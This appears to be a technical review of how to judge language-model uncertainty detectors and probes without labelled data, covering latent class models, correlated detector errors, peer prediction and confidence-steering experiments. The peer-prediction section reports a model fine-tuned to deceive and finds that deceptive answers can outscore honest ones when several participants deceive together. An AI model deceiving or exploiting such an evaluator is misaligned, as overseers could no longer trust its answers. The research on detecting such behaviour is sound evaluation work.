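In 1980, the statisticians Hui and Walter showed how to estimate the accuracy of two tests without a reference, by treating each person's true state as unknown and using the results from two populations. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the method's assumptions. The disease must be more common in one population than in the other, each test must be equally accurate in both, and the tests' errors must be independent given the true state. This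 means that once we know whether a cow is infected, knowing one test's result doesn't help us predict the other's.

With three tests, one population is enough. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains that there are then seven unknowns, which are how common the disease is and two accuracy figures for each test. Three tests can produce eight patterns of positive and negative results, which provide seven independent counts.

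Dawid and Skene published a related method in 1979 for raters who sort the same cases into categories. It estimates how common each true category is and how often each rater confuses one category with another. Methods of this kind are called latent class models because the true class is hidden. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies the Dawid–Skene method to panels of LLM judges.

### Three detectors and three covariances

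To use the three-test method on detectors, a researcher sets a threshold for each detector so that it either flags an answer or doesn't. The hidden state is whether the answer is wrong. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of right answers that it does not flag. Their sum minus 1 is Youden's index, J. J is 0 for a detector that flags right and wrong answers at the same rate and 1 for a perfect detector. For a yes-or-no flag, AUROC is 0.5 + J/2.

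Let π be the share of answers that are wrong. The covariance of two detectors is the share of answers that both flag, minus the share that both would flag if their flags were unrelated. If their errors are independent given the true state, the share that both flag is

π Se(i) Se(j) + (1 − π)(1 − Sp(i))(1 − Sp(j))

where Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. Subtracting the product of the two overall flagging rates leaves

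cov(i,j) = π(1 − π) J(i) J(j)

The detectors agree more than chance only because both respond to wrong answers, so better detectors agree more. Three detectors give three such equations, and combining them isolates the first detector:

J(1)² = cov(1,2) × cov(1,3) / [π(1 − π) × cov(2,3)]

Suppose we know that half of the answers are wrong, but not which ones, and the covariances are 0.075 for detectors 1 and 2, 0.060 for 1 and 3, and 0.050 for 2 and 3. Then J(1)² = 0.075 × 0.060 / (0.25 × 0.050) = 0.36, so J(1) is 0.6. The same method gives 0.5 for detector 2 and 0.4 for detector 3.

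Researchers seldom know π for unmarked answers. If π were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the same covariances would give 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5. This changes the values but not their order, so *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) could rank classifiers from covariances alone. In *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) estimated the accuracies themselves by also using how three classifiers vary together.

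Even then, the counts fit equally well whether 20% of the answers are wrong and the detectors tend to flag wrong answers, or 80% are wrong and the detectors tend to flag right ones. Researchers normally resolve this ambiguity by assuming that the detectors do better than chance.

Detectors return graded scores, and thresholding them discards information. *Unsupervised Evaluation and Weighted Aggregation of Ranked Predictions* (2018) therefore uses the covariances between the detectors' rankings. From these it recovers, for each detector, a number proportional to the difference in average rank between the two hidden classes. Dividing that difference by the number of items gives AUROC − 0.5.

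These methods can work well. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) combined agreement with logical constraints, such as the rule that an item can't belong to two mutually exclusive classes. On four real data sets, its estimates came within a few percent of the classifiers' true accuracy.

### When detectors share errors

Now suppose that detectors 1 and 2 both tend to flag long answers, whether right or wrong, and that this adds 0.05 to their covariance. Neither detector has become more accurate, but the estimates change:

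| Detector | True J | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when 1 and 2 share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

If two of the three detectors share a fault, the method overestimates their accuracy and underestimates the third's. This error is undetectable from the three covariances, because the independence model fits them exactly with or without the shared fault.

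A fourth detector makes it possible to check the independence assumption, because cov(1,2) × cov(3,4) must equal cov(1,3) × cov(2,4) if all the errors are independent. If the fourth detector's J is 0.5, both products are 0.00375 before the shared error is introduced. The shared error raises the first product to 0.00625 and leaves the second unchanged. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) uses mismatches of this kind to find pairs of classifiers that violate the assumption.

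The check fails in the case that matters most for internal detectors, where all of them share the same fault. Suppose half of a set of answers concern unfamiliar subjects, and 80% of those are wrong, compared with 20% of the answers about familiar subjects. Four detectors each flag 80% of the answers about unfamiliar subjects and 10% of the others, and are otherwise unrelated. Their covariances then fit the independence model perfectly, with familiarity as the hidden state, and every detector gets an estimated J of 0.70. Their true J for telling wrong answers from right ones is 0.70 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.42. The estimated AUROC is therefore 0.85, while the true AUROC is 0.71.

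### Why internal detectors are unlikely to be independent

Medical tests often share errors because they measure the same substance in the blood or because severe cases are easier for every test to detect. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives both as common reasons for the assumption to fail, and both apply to detectors. Three probes on one model's activations, like three assays on one blood sample, may all miss a wrong answer if its activations resemble those for a well-known fact.

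Some errors are also harder than others for every kind of detector. In Cheang and colleagues' study, detectors based on activations, attention and answer probability all did poorly on the associated errors. Detectors with different designs will therefore tend to succeed and fail on the same wrong answers.

Using familiar and obscure subjects as Hui and Walter's two populations wouldn't help. The model's error rates would differ between them, as the method requires, but the detectors would be less accurate on the familiar subjects, and the method also assumes that each detector is equally accurate in both populations.

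The errors of LLM judges can be strongly dependent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges. By the standard formula, k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ carry as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges, which is 2.18 for this panel. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. A measure of disagreement within the panel would be zero on those 51 items, the same as on the 290 items that all nine got right.

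*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes such correlations to overlapping training data, shared architectures and reused prompts. It notes that these factors link nearly every judge to every other, so statistical models that sort judges into separate groups fit poorly. Probes on a single model have even more in common than judges built on different models.

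### Models that allow for dependence

A latent class model can include terms for shared errors. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, tested how well this works by simulating patients whose true state they knew, 500 at a time, with four similar antibody tests and one unrelated culture test. When infected patients' antibody results were correlated and the model ignored this, its 95% interval for the culture test's specificity contained the true value in only 8.3% of runs. When the model included the right terms for this correlation, the figure was 96.9%.

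As in the example with three detectors, the model underestimated the accuracy of the only test with independent errors. A researcher who combined four probes with a human expert's verdicts could likewise underestimate the expert's accuracy. Keddie and colleagues still found that wrongly assuming independence was much better than wrongly treating culture as perfect, which gave intervals that never contained the true specificity of any test.

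Choosing the right dependence terms is hard. Keddie and colleagues also reanalysed real results from 320 patients in Thailand, assuming that culture never gives a false positive. ELISA is one of the four antibody tests.

| Antibody tests may share errors in | Culture's sensitivity | ELISA's specificity |
|---|---|---|
| No patients | 61% | 97% |
| Infected patients | 60% | 97% |
| Uninfected patients | 74% | 88% |
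| Both groups | 67% | 95% |

The last model fitted best, but the two above it fitted almost as well, even though their estimates of culture's sensitivity differ by 14 points. Subtil and colleagues cite a proof by Albert and Dodd that models with different dependence structures can fit the data equally well and give different accuracies. More data wouldn't settle the choice between such models.

Recent simulations give qualified support to allowing for dependence between tests. Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025), in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, found that the independence model did badly in most cases where the tests were dependent. A popular alternative, which attributes all the dependence to one extra trait of each patient, sometimes did even worse. A model that gives every pair of tests its own correlation did best overall.

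Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, found that including the correct terms for errors shared between tests substantially reduced bias. But researchers often don't know which tests share errors, and Okkaoglu and colleagues note that the usual checks of fit can't reliably identify them. When they included a term for every pair of tests in both infected and uninfected patients, the fitting procedure reached a stable answer in only 78% of runs, and in 43% to 59% with the largest samples.

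Another approach is to find the range of possible accuracies instead of a single estimate. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) lists every evaluation of the judges that is logically consistent with their answers, including those in which their errors are correlated. For example, if two detectors disagree on whether an answer is wrong for 30% of answers, at least one of them is mistaken each time, so one must be wrong on at least 15% of all the answers, however their errors are related. This kind of reasoning can show that a detector is inaccurate, but it can't confirm that one is accurate, because two detectors that always agree may both be wrong every time.

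### How much do existing scores agree?

*Position*, which argues that most uncertainty methods merely cluster a model's outputs, also measured how far three of them agree. One of the three, the graph method, estimates how many distinct meanings appear among sampled answers. Qwen2.5-32B answered science questions from the QASC dataset, and the paper selected the questions that each method scored as most uncertain. It then compared pairs of methods by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of questions selected by both methods divided by the number selected by at least one.

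| Pair of methods | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and P(True) | 0.080 | 0.159 | 0.229 |
| Semantic entropy and graph method | 0.134 | 0.166 | 0.266 |
| Graph method and P(True) | 0.224 | 0.319 | 0.404 |
| Expected by chance | 0.053 | 0.111 | 0.176 |

If two detectors each flagged a random share k of the questions, their similarity would be about k/(2 − k), which gives the last row. If semantic entropy and P(True) each flagged 100 of 1,000 questions, a similarity of 0.080 would mean that about 15 questions were flagged by both, compared with 10 by chance.

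*Position* concludes that the methods disagree fundamentally about which questions are uncertain. Their agreement is low, but the accuracy this implies depends on how many answers are wrong. If 10% are wrong, and the two methods are equally accurate with independent errors, the covariance formula gives each a J of about 0.23. Each would then catch only 31% of the wrong answers.

If half the answers are wrong, low overlap is much less worrying. Two detectors could each flag a random fifth of the wrong answers and no right ones, and their similarity would still be only 0.11, nearly as low as that of semantic entropy and P(True).

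The two methods may also measure different things, since a question with several good answers can have high semantic entropy even when P(True) indicates little uncertainty about the answer given. An overlap of 0.080 is a problem for the claim that both measure the chance of error, but low overlap is expected if they measure different things. High overlap wouldn't prove that either method is accurate, since both might respond to the same irrelevant feature.

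### Peer prediction

Economists have studied a related problem, which is how to reward people for honest reports that nobody can check. Peer prediction pays each person according to how well their report helps to predict other people's reports. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to evaluate language models without labels:

1. Several models, the participants, answer the same question.
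2. Another model, called the expert although it can be much weaker, estimates the probability of one participant's answer.
3. The expert reads a second participant's answer and estimates that probability again.
4. The second participant's score is the logarithm of the new probability minus the logarithm of the old one, averaged over all pairings.

If reading an answer raises the expert's estimate from 0.2 to 0.5, the score is ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. If a misleading answer lowers it to 0.1, the score is about −0.69. When all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying when everyone else is honest. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average score.

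Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas without giving it the correct answers. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, larger Llama models generally scored higher than smaller ones. In another experiment, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters.

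These results are impressive for a method that uses no labels, but they are weaker where researchers most need them. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.66 in science and mathematics and 0.33 elsewhere. It was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

A detector has to judge single answers, and the scores did this poorly. The best correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19, and with the 7-billion-parameter expert it was −0.16. The use of a yes-or-no label for correctness explains only part of this result. Qiu and colleagues say that correlations between a continuous score and such a label are always low, but a normally distributed score that perfectly separated two equal groups would still have a correlation of 0.80, and a yes-or-no label can't make a good score's correlation negative.

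With four participants and the 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two participants were deceptive. A smaller expert was less susceptible to this. Qiu and colleagues also found that weak experts could still detect deception when the participants came from different model families, so the method doesn't simply reward similar wording.

### Agreement on cheap signals

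*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) raises the more basic objection that evaluators can agree without evaluating carefully. Its main example is students who grade each other's essays. Two students who read the essays carefully might agree 80% of the time, but if both grade by the same superficial feature, such as length, spelling or layout, they agree every time with less work.

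Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme based only on the students' reports can guarantee that honest grading earns the highest reward, unless its designer already knows the distribution of honest judgements. Without that knowledge, the designer can't tell whether students are reporting the information the scheme is meant to collect or an irrelevant signal that everyone can see.

A researcher could apply peer prediction to detectors by measuring how well one detector's scores predict another's. Peer prediction's guarantee of honest reporting doesn't apply to a fixed set of detectors, because they don't choose what to report, so the result is just another measure of agreement. If researchers trained detectors to earn high peer prediction scores, the detectors could succeed by agreeing on something other than uncertainty. Two probes that both learned to report the length of the answer, or how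 familiar its subject is, would predict each other almost perfectly.

As a remedy, Gao and colleagues propose having a trusted grader, such as a teaching assistant, check a random sample of essays. Student graders earn a reward for matching the trusted grade when there is one and a fixed amount otherwise. This simpler scheme needed fewer checks to make honest grading the more rewarding choice than any of the peer prediction schemes they examined that could be combined with trusted grades. For detectors, this suggests that researchers with a limited budget should spend it on marking a random sample of answers rather than adding more detectors.

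### Is there a hidden state to estimate?

Every latent class method assumes that the items really belong to different classes. A patient has melioidosis or doesn't, whatever the tests show. Forecasts and answers about uncheckable facts are also either right or wrong. It therefore makes sense to estimate a detector's accuracy on them from agreement, provided that the other panel members draw on different evidence, such as human forecasters or a search of published sources.

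On a contested value question, it isn't clear that the model's answer can be right or wrong. If both answers to a question about assisted dying are equally acceptable, a detector's sensitivity is undefined because there are no wrong answers to detect. The calculation gives a result whether or not wrong answers exist. If the four detectors of familiarity flagged familiar and unfamiliar moral questions at the same rates as before, each would again get a J of 0.70.

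The researcher therefore has to identify the classes by comparing them with something measurable. If the flagged questions are the ones where the model's answer changes with the wording, the hidden state is instability, and if they are the ones where people disagree, it is controversy. Researchers can measure both directly, by rewording the questions or polling people, so they hardly need to infer them from agreement among detectors. Moral error, if it exists, has no such independent measure. Detectors that all tracked it could produce exactly the same covariances as detectors that all tracked controversy.

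## Testing whether the signal is internal and whether the model uses it

A detector can predict errors, human disagreement or changed answers using only information that a careful reader could find in the text. As with the probes on LLM judges, it may be detecting doubts the model has already written down. Researchers who call a detector internal therefore need to compare it with scores based only on the prompt, the reply and the output probabilities.

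A detector that beats those scores may still read information the model never uses. Researchers can test for this by changing the activations and observing whether the model hedges, declines to answer or asks for more information. They don't need an answer key to observe these behaviors.

### A model that always answered yes

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compares a model's answers, its output margin and a probe. In the main task, the model has to answer whether a candidate conclusion follows from some premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions are valid, and the rest differ from a valid one by a single edit, such as an added "not". Here the margin is the model's raw score for "YES" minus its raw score for "NO". The table gives the accuracy of the answers and the AUROC for telling valid from invalid conclusions.

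| Qwen3 model | Accuracy of answers | AUROC: margin | AUROC: probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.500 | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4 billion | 0.932 | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8 billion | 0.848 | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The smallest model answered "yes" every time, yet a probe could read the right verdict from its activations, even for logical structures absent from the probe's training data. Most of this information was already in the model's output. The margin of "yes" over "no" was higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but it was always above zero, so the model always answered "yes". Moving the cut-off from zero to a fitted value raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because it centred the margins on zero.

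The probe's advantage over the margin was 0.076 for the smallest model and only 0.008 for the largest. That small advantage can still be useful. Of the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion-parameter model judged wrongly, the probe classified 63% correctly.

The probe could partly separate correct from incorrect conclusions without the premises. With the premises removed, its AUROC was still 0.817, probably because many of the edited sentences sound implausible. Villuri and colleagues ruled out this cue in a second task, where an ant follows moves such as "3 units left" through a grid and the candidate conclusion gives its final position. Every wrong position is the correct end point of some other path, so the position alone doesn't show whether the conclusion is correct. On paths of four to six moves, the smallest model's margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581. On paths of two or three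 moves, the figures were 0.587 and 0.704. The probe's signal was clear only where the model had partly worked out the answer, as expected if the signal comes from the model's computation.

### What the text gives away

The probes had an advantage on one-word answers, which leave little text for a classifier to use, but lost it when Villuri and colleagues asked models to write the conclusions themselves. For a 4-billion-parameter model, a classifier using ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947 under strict marking and 0.970 under lenient marking. Probes reached 0.818 and 0.837, respectively. The two methods performed about equally under cruder, keyword-based marking.

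The ten simple features did well because these small models often failed in obvious ways, by writing fragments or half-conclusions. Larger models seldom fail so visibly, so the features would probably do worse on them. The result is still a reason for caution about earlier probe studies that didn't compare their probes with such features.

How much activations add depends on what the probe predicts. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved predictions of correctness by at most 3 percentage points over features of the prompt, but improved predictions of whether the model would refuse or make something up by 7.4 points. The paper's explanation is that refusing is the model's own decision, so the activations must encode it somewhere, while correctness depends on the world and the model needn't represent it.

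Activations can have a large advantage over text alone. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) used probes to find unsafe text that safety classifiers had missed. The probes caught between 29% and 81% of it, depending on the classifier and dataset. A text-only method caught at least 21 percentage points less in every case.

Activations also distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question better than simpler scores do. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe scored the right answer above a wrong one in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, compared with 52% for token probabilities and question features. Across different questions, adding activations to those simpler scores raised AUROC by only about 0.05. Much of what a probe predicts across questions is evidently question difficulty, which the question's text already indicates.

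A stricter comparison uses another language model's activations. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of a different model that read the same question. On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. Pairs of models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so anything that predicted one model's success tended to predict the other's. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for maths.

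Testing only on those questions puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. If model A is right exactly when model B is wrong, any sign in B's activations that B will succeed predicts that A will fail. The 5% is therefore evidence that activations contain some model-specific information, but it probably overstates the amount. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tuned whole models to predict correctness and found no sign of special self-knowledge. Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama3-70B's answers were right.

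These results suggest four baselines for every validation study:

- a classifier that sees only the question, which can pick up subject and difficulty
- a classifier that sees the question and the reply, including length, format and hedging phrases
- the output margin, or token probabilities for longer replies, with a fitted cut-off
- a probe on another model's activations as that model reads the same text

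Researchers should train all four baselines on the same labels as the detector, then report how much the detector adds to the four combined. Joining the features without compressing them first can give a misleading result. *Operational Proto-Introspection* compressed its 24,576 activation values before combining them with a handful of text features, because the text features otherwise received almost no weight.

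The same baselines work when the detector predicts labels other than correctness, such as whether an answer will change under rewording or whether an expert will revise a reply.

### Steering confidence

Information that a probe can read may have no effect on the model's behaviour. Steering tests for an effect by adding a direction v to the activations h at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses its direction. If v represents the model's confidence, pushing towards low confidence should make the model decline more questions.

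Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, ran such a test as part of an experiment with four phases:

1. **Baseline confidence.** A model answers 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers record the probability of its chosen option, rescaled to improve calibration, and ask separately for a confidence rating in words.
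2. **Free abstention.** The model sees the same questions with a fifth option, which is to abstain.
3. **Steering.** The researchers push the activations towards high or low confidence while the model answers half of these questions.
4. **Instructed thresholds.** The prompt tells the model to abstain if its confidence is below a stated level, which varies from 0% to 100%.

In the first phase, GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly. In the second, it abstained on 56.6% and got 69.1% of the rest right. A 0.1 rise in baseline confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 0.77. The standardised effect of confidence was roughly ten times that of question difficulty or any other alternative tested. But much of the variation in abstention had other causes, since confidence alone gave a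 pseudo-R² of 0.106 (a rough measure of how well a model fits yes-or-no outcomes, where 0 means no better than the average rate).

Steering requires access to activations, so the third phase used Gemma 3 27B. Without steering, the model abstained on about 28% of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

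Kumaran and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to examine how the push worked. It could shift probability between the real options and the abstention option, or change how readily the model abstains at a given level of confidence. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to the shift in probability and 26.2% to the change in readiness.

The mediation analysis is weaker than it sounds. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the fifth option, abstention, became more probable than each of the other four. The shift in probability is a change in the gap between abstention and the other options, so it almost restates the outcome. Kumaran and colleagues also built the steering direction by contrasting questions with large and small gaps. The direction may therefore control a tendency to choose the fifth option, and they describe no comparison with random directions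 in their methods.

The accuracy figures suggest that steering Gemma towards low confidence removed wrong answers at only a slightly higher rate than right ones. Under the strongest push towards low confidence, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. Under the opposite push, it answered 93% and got 53.7% right. If it still got 59.2% of the first group right, its accuracy on the extra questions was about 51%.

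In the fourth phase, GPT-4o responded to both the instructed threshold and its own baseline confidence, with standardised effects of 1.03 and 1.09. If it had followed the instruction literally, then at a confidence of 80% it would have answered whenever the threshold was below 80%, but it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%. Gemma barely responded to the original prompt, so Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that worked best. Gemma's result therefore shows that it can use its confidence this way with a suitable prompt, not that it usually does.

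### Confidence that guides the model but not the reader

Probes on Gemma's activations just before it answered explained up to 58% of the variance in its rescaled output confidence and 39% of the variance in its stated confidence. But a probe for correctness at the same position reached an AUROC of only 0.59. A signal can evidently be the confidence a model uses and still predict correctness poorly.

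Output confidence did little better, with an AUROC of about 0.63 on these questions. It reached 0.81 on a separate calibration set, so the exact size of the split is uncertain.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a follow-up, found the same pattern more clearly. Kumaran had models answer questions and rate their confidence, and only later asked them whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. The pattern also held in models that reason at length before they answer.

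Some of that difference would arise even if the rating were just a noisy estimate of correctness, because a graded score that drives a yes-or-no decision predicts the decision better than it predicts the truth. To check for this, Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that the output probabilities could explain. For models that don't reason first, what remained still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

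Activations from Gemma 4 31B showed the same split. Immediately after the model answered, and before the prompt mentioned abstention, one probe predicted whether the model would later abstain (AUROC 0.94) and another predicted whether its answer was correct (AUROC 0.66). The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of −0.01.

Kumaran also steered this model with a direction built from high and low confidence ratings, after removing the part it shared with output confidence. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. This is better evidence than the earlier steering result because the direction came from questions with no abstention option.

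### A signal for being on the right track

The same kind of confidence may affect more than abstention. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B's activations that tracks whether the model expects its current approach to succeed. They used 300 synthetic conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and learns only whether each attempt worked. After the player discovers the rule, its next paragraph satisfies the rule at some point. The value axis is the average activation after that point minus the average before it.

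On competition maths problems, the axis separated solutions that the model later rated as correct from those it rated as doubtful, with an AUROC above 0.75. Steering towards high value produced more "yes" answers to whether a partial solution would succeed and fewer to whether it would fail, so the steering didn't simply favour the word "yes". It also reduced code comments and backtracking, which the researchers identified by phrases such as "Wait". Steering towards low value had the opposite effects.

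But the axis also responds to things unrelated to correctness. Jiang and colleagues trained copies of the model to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit", over others in a list. Training raised the preferred word's value on the axis. When asked to use that word in function and variable names, the model wrote fewer comments in its code, as if it were more confident in its solution, although the solution was no better.

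On real user prompts, the signal's values for "is Taiwan China?" and a request for a synopsis of *Swan Lake* were among the lowest. Its values were highest for requests to extract facts from a passage in a fixed format. The model did not show this pattern before post-training. A low value on a political question might therefore reflect training to be careful with the subject, and a low value on an open-ended request might mean only that success is hard to define. Neither would show that the model doubts a particular claim, although either could change how it replies.

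### Asking can change what the detector reads

A simple way to check an internal detector is to ask the model how confident it is and compare its answer with the detector's reading. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) shows why this can mislead. It studied feelings rather than confidence, using probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. At each turn of 100 conversations per model, the researchers asked the model for a rating from 0 to 9, such as how happy it was, and read the probes before and after the question.

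The ratings tracked the probes' scores more closely after the question than before it. Among the cases with a clear positive relationship, the probe explained 13.6% of the variance in the ratings when read after the question and 2.0% when read before. The question shifted the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its score at the start of the model's next ordinary reply. A neutral question about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as much.

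The ratings weren't specific either. Each rating should be most strongly related to the probe for the feeling it asks about, but this was true in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and feeling. Steering along the matching probe did change the rating as expected in 25 of the 32. In two small models, Martorell and Bianchi compared these effects with those of 20 random directions of the same size. Only four of the eight probe directions had a larger effect than every random one.

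Confidence may behave differently, but tests of a confidence detector can use the same precautions. Researchers should record the detector's score before asking the model about its confidence, compare the effect of asking with that of a neutral question, and check whether the model's confidence rating follows another probe more closely than it follows the detector.

### Why a change in abstention isn't enough

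Models decline questions for reasons other than doubt. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) built separate activation directions for ambiguous questions, questions about invented things and harmful requests. Each came from 64 pairs of prompts that differed only in the relevant phrase, such as "the film Casino Royale" and "the 2006 film Casino Royale". Adding these directions to the middle layers of Qwen3-4B tended to increase abstention and subtracting them reduced it, while random directions had no effect.

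The directions partly overlapped, with cosines of 0.09 to 0.19, and steering with one could affect the model's answers to questions associated with the others. In one example, the model didn't recognise a character in a film and gave no name. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the direction for harmful requests, the model invented an actress who supposedly played her. A researcher who saw only this change in behaviour might think that the subtraction had raised the model's confidence in its knowledge, even though the direction came from harmful and harmless requests.

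A request for the right missing detail is better evidence about the source of the model's uncertainty than a plain refusal. For example, when asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, the model first gave a confident wrong date. After being steered along the direction for ambiguous questions, it asked which bill the user meant.

### An experiment for advice and value judgements

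Researchers could run a steering test on questions without an answer key as follows:

1. Fix the detector's direction, the layer and the strength of the push on separate questions, keeping to strengths at which replies stay fluent.
2. Write 100 requests for advice in two versions, one of which leaves out an important fact. For example, someone asks whether to sell her house but doesn't say whether she has anywhere else to live. Add 100 value questions.
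3. Record the detector's score on every question before asking the model anything about its confidence.
4. Generate replies without steering, with pushes towards high and low uncertainty, and with pushes along 20 random directions of the same size.
5. Have people who don't know how each reply was produced record whether it hedges, declines or asks for information, and which information it asks for.

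Suppose researchers steer the model with the detector's direction and with 20 random ones. If the detector's direction were no different from a random one, it would have the largest effect only one time in 21, or about 5%. This test is fairly easy to pass, because most random directions don't correspond to anything the model represents. Researchers should therefore also steer with directions for harmful requests, familiarity and reply length, scaled to the same size.

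Here is an invented result:

| Push | Hedges on value questions | Asks for the missing fact | Asks for it when already given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% | 2% |
| Towards uncertainty | 65% | 45% | 4% |
| Towards confidence | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 20 random directions | 35–46% | 15–26% | 1–4% |
| Direction for harmful requests | 70% | 22% | 2% |

The direction for harmful requests makes the model more cautious on value questions but hardly affects whether it asks for the missing fact. The detector's direction affects both, as we would expect if the model uses it as a signal of uncertainty.

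A second test would use a natural change in the score. Suppose the score is s when the fact is missing and falls once the user supplies it. Researchers could then restore the old score without removing the fact:

h′ = h + (s − w·h)w

Here w is the detector's direction, scaled to length 1, and w·h is the current score. If the model starts asking for more information again, the fall in the score was probably part of the reason it had stopped. This push stays within the range that the questions produce, whereas a strong push can create activations that never occur in normal use. Pushes along the random directions would again have to be the same size.

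A push might also change only the tone of a reply. On value questions, researchers could check this by asking for a verdict on the same question in many wordings. If pushing towards uncertainty adds "perhaps" to the replies but leaves the verdicts just as stable, the direction probably controls hedging language. If the verdicts also change more often across wordings, the direction affects the model's view as well.

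Even the best steering result would not show whether the model's confidence is justified. A model might hedge about assisted dying because the arguments are balanced, because people disagree, or because post-training taught it to be careful with the subject, and steering could produce the same results in all three cases. Those results would support the claim that the detector reads a confidence signal the model uses, but they couldn't establish how likely the model is to be wrong or how people would be expected to split on the question.

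A failed steering test wouldn't prove that the detector is useless, either. As in the logic task, a detector can be accurate about something that doesn't affect the model's answers. On a value question, though, researchers would need evidence from outside the model to know whether the detector was accurate.
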